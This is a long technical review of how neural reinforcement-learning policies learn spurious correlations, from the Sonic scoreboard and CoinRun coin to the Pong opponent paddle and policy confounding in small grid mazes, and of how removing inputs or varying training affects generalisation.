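# Spurious correlations in neural reinforcement-learning policies, and how removing inputs affects generalisation

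## What a policy observes and what makes a correlation spurious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It learns a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In a neural policy, this rule is a neural network. Training can make the policy's actions depend on the wrong part of the observation, in which case the policy works in training but fails elsewhere.

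Suppose an agent learns to drive a simulated car using a camera view of the road, the car's speed and the state of a dashboard light. On every training track, the light comes on shortly before each corner. Braking before a corner keeps the car on the road, which earns reward, so training strengthens whatever makes the car brake there. An on/off light is an easier signal to use than the shape of the road in a camera image, so the agent learns to brake when the light comes on. This works on the training tracks. But if the agent then drives a car where the same light means low fuel, it enters the first corner at full speed because the light is off, and later brakes hard on an empty straight because the light has come on.

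On those tracks, responding to the light makes a policy brake at the same moments as responding to the road would, so it collects the same reward. Reward is the only training signal, so nothing in training penalised this policy. The link between the light and braking is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not in general.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

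An agent acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation: where the car is, how fast it moves, how the track runs, how much grip the tyres have. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and chooses an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a single number. The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

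Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return.

Each component of the observation (a sensor reading, a pixel, a camera view) is an input to the policy. When one observation leaves out something important, designers often add earlier observations to it, and the history then becomes a further group of inputs. Three standard training algorithms get from reward to policy in different ways:

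- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between collecting data with the current policy and making several limited updates to the policy from that data.
- DQN (deep Q-network), from Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), trains a network to estimate the return that will follow each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.
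- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), extends this to continuous actions such as steering: one network outputs the action and a second estimates its return.

PPO learns only from experience collected by its latest policy, while DQN and DDPG also learn from stored older experience. This difference matters for policy confounding, in which the agent's own repeated behaviour creates a spurious correlation.

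Imitation learning trains a policy without a reward. Recordings of an expert performing the task pair each observation with the expert's action, and the policy learns to produce the same action from the same observation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, this is ordinary supervised learning, and the policy does not act until training is over. Its own actions then determine what it observes next, so its observations can drift away from those in the recordings.

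The dashboard light above is a variant of an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In the original, the light is a brake indicator that comes on because the driver brakes, and a policy that copies the recordings learns to brake only when the light is already on. A reinforcement-learning agent would have trouble keeping this habit, because it would never start to brake, would crash during training and would lose reward. The imitator gets no such correction. A policy that follows the light before corners, however, does well in training by either method. Applying findings about imitation to reinforcement learning therefore takes some care, although the underlying mistake is similar. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the imitation problem a standing hazard, for which each known instance has so far needed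 its own fix or burdensome further questions to the expert.

### Levels and the generalisation gap

A level is one instance of a task: one map, one track, one background. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describe each level by a context, such as a random seed or a list of parameters, which stays fixed throughout an episode and determines everything about the level except which actions exist. The agent trains on one set of levels and faces another at test, with no further learning in between. The generalisation gap of a policy π is

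GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels),

where R is the expected return, averaged over the levels in the set.

A small gap between training and test returns is desirable only if the returns themselves are high. Suppose one driving policy averages 90 on its training tracks and 60 on new ones, while another averages 50 and 45. The second policy has a gap of 5, compared with 30 for the first, but it performs worse on both sets of tracks. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap only as a supplement to the test return.

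Measuring any of this requires many levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels are generated by algorithm. Agents usually train on 200 levels at the easy setting or 500 at the hard one, and are then tested on the full range. One of the games is CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. It comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019).

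In that protocol, the same generator produces the training and test levels. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions that training did not cover, such as a much larger grid or, for the driving agent, a car with different wiring. Same-generator tests can miss a spurious correlation. If the generator always switches the light on before corners, it also does so on unseen tracks, and a policy that follows the light performs as well there as on the training tracks.

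Out-of-distribution tests have the opposite weakness, because a policy can fail them without having learned any false link. If the camera is mounted half a metre lower, every image changes, and a policy that correctly steers by the shape of the road may still drive off it because it has never received such images. This change in an input's values between training and test is called input shift. Removing the input protects against both input shift and false links, so an experimenter cannot tell from an improvement alone which of the two caused the failures. Researchers on imitation learning have also disagreed about this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites earlier work that attributed failures to input shift caused by the policy's own actions, rather than to causal confusion.

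### Needed, redundant and distracting inputs

An input can be needed, redundant or distracting, depending on how a good policy could use it. A needed input is one without which even the best policy would earn less reward. The driving agent needs the camera view because nothing else shows where an unfamiliar road goes. A redundant input carries useful information that the other inputs already supply. An odometer that counts metres from the start line would be redundant because it gives the position of the next corner on a familiar track, which the camera also shows. A distracting input has no bearing on the right action. The colour of the sky is one example, and the dashboard light is another if the task includes cars with different wiring.

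If every car the agent would ever drive switched its light on before corners, the light would be a redundant input rather than a spurious one. How an input is classified also depends on which other inputs are present. If the car has two speedometers, neither is needed while the other is present, because both supply the same information. A designer who tests inputs one at a time could find that each speedometer is safe to remove, then remove both and ruin the policy.

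Any kind of input can have a spurious correlation, because the fault is in the link between the input and the action. The light is a distracting input. With the odometer, the agent might learn to brake at 400 metres, which is right on a track that has a corner there but wrong on most others, even though the odometer is always accurate. False links also form with needed inputs such as speed, which the driver must know to decide how hard to brake. The best-known example is the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns from demonstrations that a stopped car stays stopped, because at most moments when a recorded car is standing still, the driver is keeping it still. Removing the light breaks its false link and loses no useful information, but removing the speed to break its false link also takes away information the agent needs to drive properly.

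Many published definitions classify the inputs rather than the links. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, divides input features into those relevant to the task and the rest, and counts any correlation between the rest and the target as spurious. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), on agents that learn by reinforcement when to call tools such as web search, writes an input as x = (x_c, a), with causal features x_c and a spurious attribute a. This approach fits the light well, but it doesn't cover a false link to the speed, because the speed is relevant to the task.

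The word "spurious" also has an older meaning in statistics, where it describes a non-causal correlation that comes from chance or from a third variable behind both quantities. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found very few who relied on a formal causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it generalised, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. These tests can disagree with the statistical one. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Generalisation seems the right test for a policy that has to act on new levels,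 because a non-causal cue does no harm as long as the correlation holds wherever the agent goes.

The remedy for a spurious correlation depends on its source. The 2024 survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data sampling creates. Warning signs do stand before many sharp corners, so a policy that brakes only at signs has learned a correlation that would remain in a larger and more representative set of roads. The light comes on before every corner only because of which cars the training included, so adding a few cars with different wiring would break that correlation.

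### How few inputs are enough

If some inputs can go, there ought to be a way to say when enough remain. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, in *Bad Habits* (2023), treat a state s as a list of variables and a state representation Φ(s) as a selection from that list. A selection is sufficient if it meets two conditions for every state s and action a, where s′ is the next state:

- Rewards: R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a). Any two states that agree on the selected inputs give the same reward for the same action.
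- Transitions: Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a). The current values of the selected inputs, together with the action, predict their next values as well as the full state would.

A minimal state representation is a set of inputs that is sufficient to predict rewards and transitions everywhere in the task, but would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed.

The driving agent fails the first condition if it observes only the speed and the light. Two states can have the same speed and the light on, with the car just before a corner in one and on a straight in the other. Braking keeps the car on the road in the first state and only loses time in the second, so the rewards differ. If the agent instead keeps the camera and the speed and drops the light, both conditions hold, assuming that the camera and the speed describe the road and the car well enough. These inputs do not need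 to predict when the light will next come on, because the second condition concerns only the inputs that are kept.

The conditions must hold in every state, including states that the agent hardly ever visits. If they only had to hold on the training tracks, the speed and the light would come much closer to meeting them. A task can also have several minimal representations, as with the two speedometers, where either will do. Suau and colleagues add that computing such a representation is typically intractable, so it serves more as a standard for judging a choice of inputs than as a method for making one.

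The standard is also stricter than good driving requires. If a second lamp showed whether today's race counts for double points, the minimal representation would include it, because predicting the reward requires it. But the best way to drive would be the same whether the lamp was on or off, so it is not a needed input by the definition above. Jong and Stone made a related point about when an agent should ignore a feature. The usual criterion, that the simplified states must share the same one-step predictions, requires the true model of the environment. They proposed "policy irrelevance" as an alternative, which depends on whether the feature changes the best action.

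A policy may need even less than this at any one moment. On a long straight, the sight of clear road ahead is enough to settle that the car should accelerate. Near a corner the speed matters as well, and with another car alongside, so does the mirror. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), call a policy sparse-dependent if

π(s) = π(φ(s)),

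where φ(s) keeps a small subset of the inputs in s, and the subset can change from state to state. The equation means that the policy would choose the same action from the kept inputs as from all of them. Their illustration is a game in which the agent has to collect a coin at the far right. Two screens look quite unlike each other, but the right move is the same in both, and it depends only on the agent's surroundings, the space to its right and the place of the coin. Reduced to those areas, the screens are almost identical, so a policy that has learned what to do on one has a good chance of doing it on the other.

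Horsch and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum according to how much of the input an agent can ignore, from quick-reaction games, where the agent's immediate surroundings are enough, to mazes, where almost any part of the picture may affect the next move. Because the inputs that matter change from state to state, a designer can achieve only so much by deleting some permanently. The mirror is useless on most of the lap, but without it the driver cannot see the car beside it. The alternative is to let a network choose its inputs in each state, for instance by multiplying them by a mask, a set of numbers usually between 0 and 1, so that some drop out.

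## Correlations already present in the training environments

Some spurious correlations exist in the training levels before the agent takes its first action, as with the dashboard light that came on before corners. Video games contain many similar patterns: the background scrolls as the character advances, a clock counts up, and the prize is in the same place in every level. Researchers can also change one feature of a game level without changing the rest, so most of the experiments use games.

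### One task with many appearances

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the problem by keeping the task the same on every level and changing only what the agent observes. Let s be the underlying state of a game, such as the positions of the character and the monsters, and let θ identify the level. The agent receives the observation

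φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f produces features that work the same way on every level, such as the character, monsters and items. The function g_θ produces features that depend on the level, such as clouds and background textures, and h combines the two into one image. The actions, the rewards and the way one state leads to the next do not depend on θ, so a policy that uses only f(s) earns the same return on every level. If a policy also uses g_θ(s), its return can fall when the level changes, which Song and colleagues call observational overfitting.

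Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these levels are a single task that the agent observes in different ways. On this view, the policy fails because it overfits, as in supervised learning, by fitting the training observations without learning the rule behind them.

The level-specific part can predict the right action because it is also computed from the state s. Suppose on one level a pit appears just as a large cloud reaches the left edge of the screen. A policy can jump when it observes the pit, which belongs to f(s), or when the cloud reaches the edge, which belongs to g_θ(s). Either rule clears the pit and earns the same reward, and so does any mixture of the two. Song and colleagues prove the result for mixtures in a simple linear control problem.

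The cloud rule fails on a second level with different scenery, so training on both levels penalises it. But the network can then learn a separate cue for each level, jumping when the large cloud reaches the edge in one and when a certain palm tree does in the other. These cues work on all the training levels but don't help on a new one. Each extra level adds another cue to memorise, while the rule about pits stays the same, so with enough levels the pit rule should become easier to learn.

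Song and colleagues measured how much networks can memorise in this way by showing them only g_θ(s). Nothing a network learns from this part carries over to new levels, so any success in training must come from memory. They compared three image networks on a simple control task. NatureCNN, a small network from early work on Atari games, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, which has more layers, could memorise 2 but not 5. A larger version of IMPALA, which had the most parameters of the three, memorised the least and could not manage even 2 levels. Song and colleagues suggest that its residual connections, which let signals skip layers, push training towards simpler solutions.

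### The scoreboard in Sonic

The model came from an experiment with Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character mostly runs right and the reward increases with horizontal distance. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then measured their average reward from various starting positions on 11 unseen levels.

The first analysis of the agents used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard in the top left corner, which includes a timer, as well as clouds and textures in the background. All of these change as the agent advances through a level. The game is largely deterministic, so an agent that plays a level the same way each time reaches each obstacle at the same second. The background slides backwards as the character runs forwards.

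A saliency map can only suggest that a policy relies on something in a harmful way, so the researchers also changed the observation. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 in training, so the scoreboard carried enough information to play the training levels. This does not show that an agent that saw the whole screen would use the scoreboard, since it could use the obstacles instead.

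Song and colleagues also tested this directly by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The average test reward rose from 1052 to 1141 with NatureCNN and from 1130 to 1250 with IMPALA. These gains are about two and three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. The improvement in generalisation is good evidence that agents trained with the scoreboard visible had been relying on it.

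The improvement was only about 10%, and test rewards stayed far below the 5,000 reached in training, although the different starting positions make the two figures hard to compare exactly. The agents could still use the clouds and textures. Sonic's levels also differ in their layout, which the model with f and g_θ holds fixed, so an agent could do badly on new levels even if it had learned no spurious correlations.

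### The coin in CoinRun

More training levels help against the clouds because the clouds differ from level to level, but they do not help if the misleading pattern is the same on every level. CoinRun has such a pattern because its coin is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which ended the episode. The coin lay in its usual place next to a wall during training, and at a random reachable place during testing.

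The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable under new conditions but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. In a capability failure, the agent gets stuck or dies. Moving right and moving to the coin had earned exactly the same reward on all 100,000 levels, so training on more levels of that kind would not have separated them.

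A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin on 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

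Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels, the agents misgeneralised far less, and randomising more levels helped further. The size of the effect at 2% is surprising, because if an agent that ignores the coin still hits a randomly placed one about 55% of the time, it would miss the coin on only 0.9% of all training levels (45% of 2%). This small loss of reward was apparently enough to make the agents follow the coin rather than the direction.

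*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with a different kind of variation. Placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere at test. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents had to find a piece of cheese that at first always lay in the upper right corner. Enlarging the region in which the cheese could lie improved test performance, but the agents kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed seems to depend heavily on the task.

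It also took an intervention to show that the CoinRun agents had learned to move right rather than to reach the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the return from each state, had instead learned to associate high return with the wall. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Maps of the critic's inputs highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. From this evidence alone, the agent would seem to be heading for the wall.

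In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the training reward equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour whichever cue is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

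### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and an opponent use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sampled positions from 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore put its paddle in roughly the right place by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

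While working on policies that people can read, Delfosse and colleagues discovered that agents rely on correlations already present in the training environments. These policies receive a list of objects and their positions, and they end up as decision trees that choose each action through a series of explicit comparisons. One tree for Pong chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more dependable signal.

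Saliency maps of ordinary image-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a good player. But when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, which kept playing invisibly, the agents dropped to the level of random play. The maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they did not show that the agents were using it to locate the ball.

Hiding the paddle also produces images unlike any in training, so input shift could explain part of this drop. A variant called "lazy enemy" avoids most of this problem. The opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent and moves again once the agent has returned it. All the objects look as they did in training, and only the relation between the paddle and the ball changes. The source code of Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to alter a game by overwriting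 its memory while it runs.

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which also lacked some other inputs, such as colours. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had every input, and they could also play against the hidden opponent. Removing the opponent made no measurable difference in these scores, although knowing something about the opponent might in principle help an agent aim its shots.

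### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied the same approach to 17 games, mostly making them easier. If an agent does badly on a harder version, the added difficulty may be the reason, but that can't explain doing badly on an easier one. To check that the changes were simplifications, they had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play a changed version. The players improved on 13 of the games, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

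The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The table gives some of their scores before and after the change. IMPALA here means agents trained with the distributed learning system that the network is named after.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
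| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4173 → 475 | 1406 → 1158 | 11514 → 8252 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9669 → 19 | 13525 → 0 | 6244 → 0 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change,

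PC = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|,

where M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each on the modified or the original game. A value of −100% means that the agent has become no better than random. Random play scores about −20.7 in ordinary Pong. If it scores the same against the lazy opponent, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of about −85%.

Pong is the clearest case of a spurious correlation in this table, because the change breaks one known correlation and the earlier work had already traced how agents use it. The cause is less certain in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road. PPO probably had not learned to advance only when cars were moving, because its score rose from 31 to 39 in another variant that stops the cars at the edge.

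Breakout looks more like input shift. A policy could follow the ball for the right reason and still lose track of it when its colour changes. In support of this, PPO agents that received only a mask of where the objects were, without their colours, scored 259 before the colour change and 256 after it. The same kind of input did not help in Freeway, where the change was to the cars' behaviour. The score fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped.

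The agent's failure in Kangaroo has a different explanation. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward. An agent that stays there to punch has correctly learned what the original game rewards, and the simplified version removes that source of reward. The agent's score of zero in the simplified version shows that it never learned to climb, but the fault lies more in the reward than in a spurious correlation.

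IMPALA is the main exception to the pattern. It lost only 3 points against the lazy opponent, and its average across all the changed games stayed above that of expert human players. But it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how it collects data and its smoother policy updates may help, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation for Pong may be that IMPALA never learned to exploit the paddle as fully, since it scored only 9 in the original game, while most of the others scored 18 or more.

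The most recent tests cover more kinds of change. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, for example by moving the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games usually performed worse on the modified versions and rarely performed better. The rewritten games also run much faster, so an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. This makes it practical to train an agent, guess which cue it uses and test the guess within a day.

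Not all of these changes make the games easier, and agents can be sensitive to very small differences that have nothing to do with a spurious correlation. In *Physical Atari* (2026), robots learned to play six games for six hours. Every policy did better on the robot that had learned it than on another robot of the same design, and in Pong even a tiny mismatch in timing greatly reduced performance. To attribute a drop in score to a spurious correlation, an experimenter needs to break that correlation and change as little else as possible, as the lazy opponent does.

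## Correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates

In CoinRun, the coin was at the far right before the agent acted, but other correlations appear only because of how the agent behaves. An agent that explores at random reaches most places by many routes, but as it learns, it settles on a few routes and repeats them. Inputs that were independent during exploration then start to vary together, and the network can use one in place of another. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the policy affects both the agent's current and later observations and so makes them correlated.

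Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that learns two errands, fetching coffee and making copies. The short way to the coffee machine avoids the printer room, so the robot normally enters that room only when someone wants copies. If something blocks the short way, the robot has to fetch coffee by way of the printer room, and it may come back with copies instead. The robot knows both errands and every room on the longer route, but the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that leads it to the printer room, is new. They call the ability to cope with new trajectories "out-of-trajectory generalisation". Exposing the fault does not require unseen levels, but a test on the usual level from the usual starting point would miss it.

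### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts on the left, where a green or purple signal shows which goal is correct. It sees the signal only in the starting cell but observes its location at every step. Its policy also receives a stack of past observations, so the agent can remember the signal. The reward is +1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 per step to encourage the agent to take a shortest path.

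Training goes through four stages:

1. At first the agent wanders. It can end up in the upper or the lower row after either signal, so its location gives no clue to the correct goal. To choose correctly, a policy has to use both the signal and the location.
2. The agent finds a short path to each goal. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper path, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower path. Other shortest paths exist, but the two it has settled on do not overlap.
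3. Every visit to the upper path now follows a green signal, and every visit to the lower path follows a purple one. The location has become a perfect stand-in for the signal.
4. The network stops using the signal after the first step. This costs no reward, so nothing in training corrects it.

At test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from the upper row to the lower, or vice versa. If the signal was green, the agent moves up, slips down on the ice and continues along the lower path, which it otherwise takes only after purple signals. It then enters the purple goal and receives −1.

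The agent could walk between the two rows in the original maze, and probably did so while exploring. Input shift is therefore a less likely explanation here than in some of the modified Atari games.

Suau and colleagues also checked directly that the policy ignores the signal. They changed only the signal in the stack of observations, from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed in each cell. Before training, the change had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right cell, just before the goal, so the network had learned to use the signal where the agent chooses a goal. By 100,000 steps the network had lost this ability, and the signal mattered only in the starting cell.

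### Inputs that are enough for only one policy

A minimal state representation has to predict rewards and transitions everywhere in the task. Suau and colleagues define a weaker standard that applies only where a particular policy π goes. A representation Φ is π-Markov, or sufficient under π, if two conditions hold for every state s that π visits and every action a that π may take there:

- Rewards: R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a).
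- Transitions: Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

The superscript π means that only states visited under π count. In the T-Maze, the signal and the location together form a minimal state representation. Once the agent follows its two fixed paths, the location alone is sufficient under its policy from the second step onwards. In the extreme case, a policy that never leaves the starting cell needs no inputs, because the same thing happens at every step.

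The formal definition of policy confounding compares two ways for the agent to get into a situation. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

The do-operator, which comes from the study of causation, distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. On the left of each inequality, the agent has reached the situation by following its policy. On the right, an experimenter sets the inputs in Φ to the same values and considers every state that fits them, including states the policy never visits. An agent that reaches the green goal by following its policy always earns +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter puts the agent there, the reward can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The ice has much the same effect as the experimenter,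 because it moves the agent regardless of the signal.

By Theorem 1, if a representation is sufficient under π but, in some state, uses only part of the inputs in a minimal state representation, then π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. If π did not confound the representation, its predictions would hold in all states that share the selected inputs, whether or not π visits them. The smaller set of inputs would then be sufficient everywhere, so the larger set could not have been minimal.

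The theorem implies that if an agent drops part of a minimal representation, its predictions will be wrong in some states. If the predictions still work, it is because the agent's policy avoids those states. The theorem concerns predictions, though, and a wrong prediction need not lead to a wrong action, as with the lamp for double points.

By Proposition 2, a smallest set of inputs for one policy can also contain an input that belongs to no minimal state representation. Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent observes its location and a step counter, and must reach a goal while avoiding penalty cells. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the counter determines its location. The policy could then choose every move from the counter alone, although a good policy needs only the location. After a single delay, the counter would no longer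 match the location, and the agent would make all its later moves in the wrong cells. The timer in Sonic can work the same way.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in the T-Maze and two other small worlds and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In each world, one input can replace another as long as the agent keeps to its usual path.

| World | What the policy can ignore | What replaces it | Change at test |
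|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal at the start | Location | Ice moves the agent between rows |
| Key2Door | Whether the agent has collected the key | Location | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | The row | The column | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. It does not observe whether it has the key, so it has to remember where it has been. In Diversion, the current observation contains both the row and the column, so the problem can arise even when the agent does not need memory.

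In all three worlds, PPO's return in the changed version rose at first along with its training return, then fell once the agent had committed to a path. DQN kept performing optimally in both the original and changed versions long after it had converged, probably because it learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that still contains the varied routes of earlier policies.

The size of the buffer matters because new experience pushes out the oldest. In the T-Maze, DQN generalised well with a buffer of 100,000 steps, but with a buffer of 10,000 its test return fell as experience from the latest policies filled the buffer. Buffer size also affected test performance in the other two worlds. A large buffer may only delay the problem, since a long enough training run would still push out the early exploration.

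Continued exploration can make up for a small buffer. DQN's rate of random actions normally fell to zero after 20,000 steps, but when Suau and colleagues kept it at 10%, DQN generalised in the T-Maze even with the small buffer. They also replaced PPO's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. PPO's test return then stayed high in the T-Maze. The noise also helped in Diversion but was not enough in Key2Door.

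A later calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why. It uses a slightly different Key2Door, in which the agent observes whether it has the key and can only move left or right. If the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the last cell before the door. Replacing 20% of a perfect policy's actions with random ones would leave about 90% of its actions correct, because half of the random moves would be right. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits. Random moves therefore produce few examples of the agent near the door without the key. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a few random moves can take the agent from one path to the other.

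### Giving rare failures more weight

If informative failures are rare, training could give each one more weight. Suau argues that a standard technique already does this. Instead of weighting an action by its expected return Q(s, a), many algorithms use its advantage, which is the difference between that return and the average return V from the same situation. If the network estimating V ignores the key, its average for a location includes visits with and without the key. The advantage is then

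A(s, a) = [1 − P^π(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where P^π(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among all the cases that share the same selected inputs, and Q̃ is the average return of the other cases. The more common a case is, the less weight it gets.

The table shows this for the last cell before the door. The expected return from moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

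| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses the expected return as the weight, every success strengthens the habit of moving right, while a failure has a weight of zero and does not weaken it. If training uses the advantage, routine successes soon have almost no effect, but a failure has a large one. The two methods would produce the same average update with unlimited data, but they differ in practice because real training uses small batches, many of which contain no failures.

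In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the changed versions of all three worlds, while those trained on expected returns did poorly in the changed versions. The results were similar with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Larger batches helped the agents trained on expected returns in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

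These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, because PPO normally uses advantages and still failed. Suau attributes the failure to normalisation, which most versions of PPO use to rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. A batch of routine successes, with advantages close to zero, then regains its full influence on the policy. Consistent with this, agents trained with normalisation failed the changed version of Key2Door.

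The weighting may not explain all of the benefit, some of which could come from more varied experience. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of paths, while those trained on expected returns settled on one path for each signal. Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks, because all three worlds were built to expose policy confounding.

### Starting from unfamiliar states

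There is some evidence from larger tasks that agents fail in states outside their own trajectories. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, then had each agent take over partway through another agent's successful run. Success was still possible from the takeover states, since the first agent had gone on to do well from them.

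On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, PPO agents fell in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents, compared with 3.9% of ordinary tests. Agents trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from a replay buffer as DQN does, fell in 38.0% of takeovers from other SAC agents, compared with 0.92% of ordinary tests. A replay buffer therefore does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar trajectories. On Ant, a four-legged robot that is easier to balance, the failure rates after takeovers were only 3.5% for PPO and 2.7% for SAC.

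Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. Each agent held the robot's upper body in its own way, and a policy could come to depend on that posture. But Lan and colleagues did not test which inputs the policies used. Another agent's posture may have been new to the policy, in which case input shift would explain the failures without any spurious correlation.

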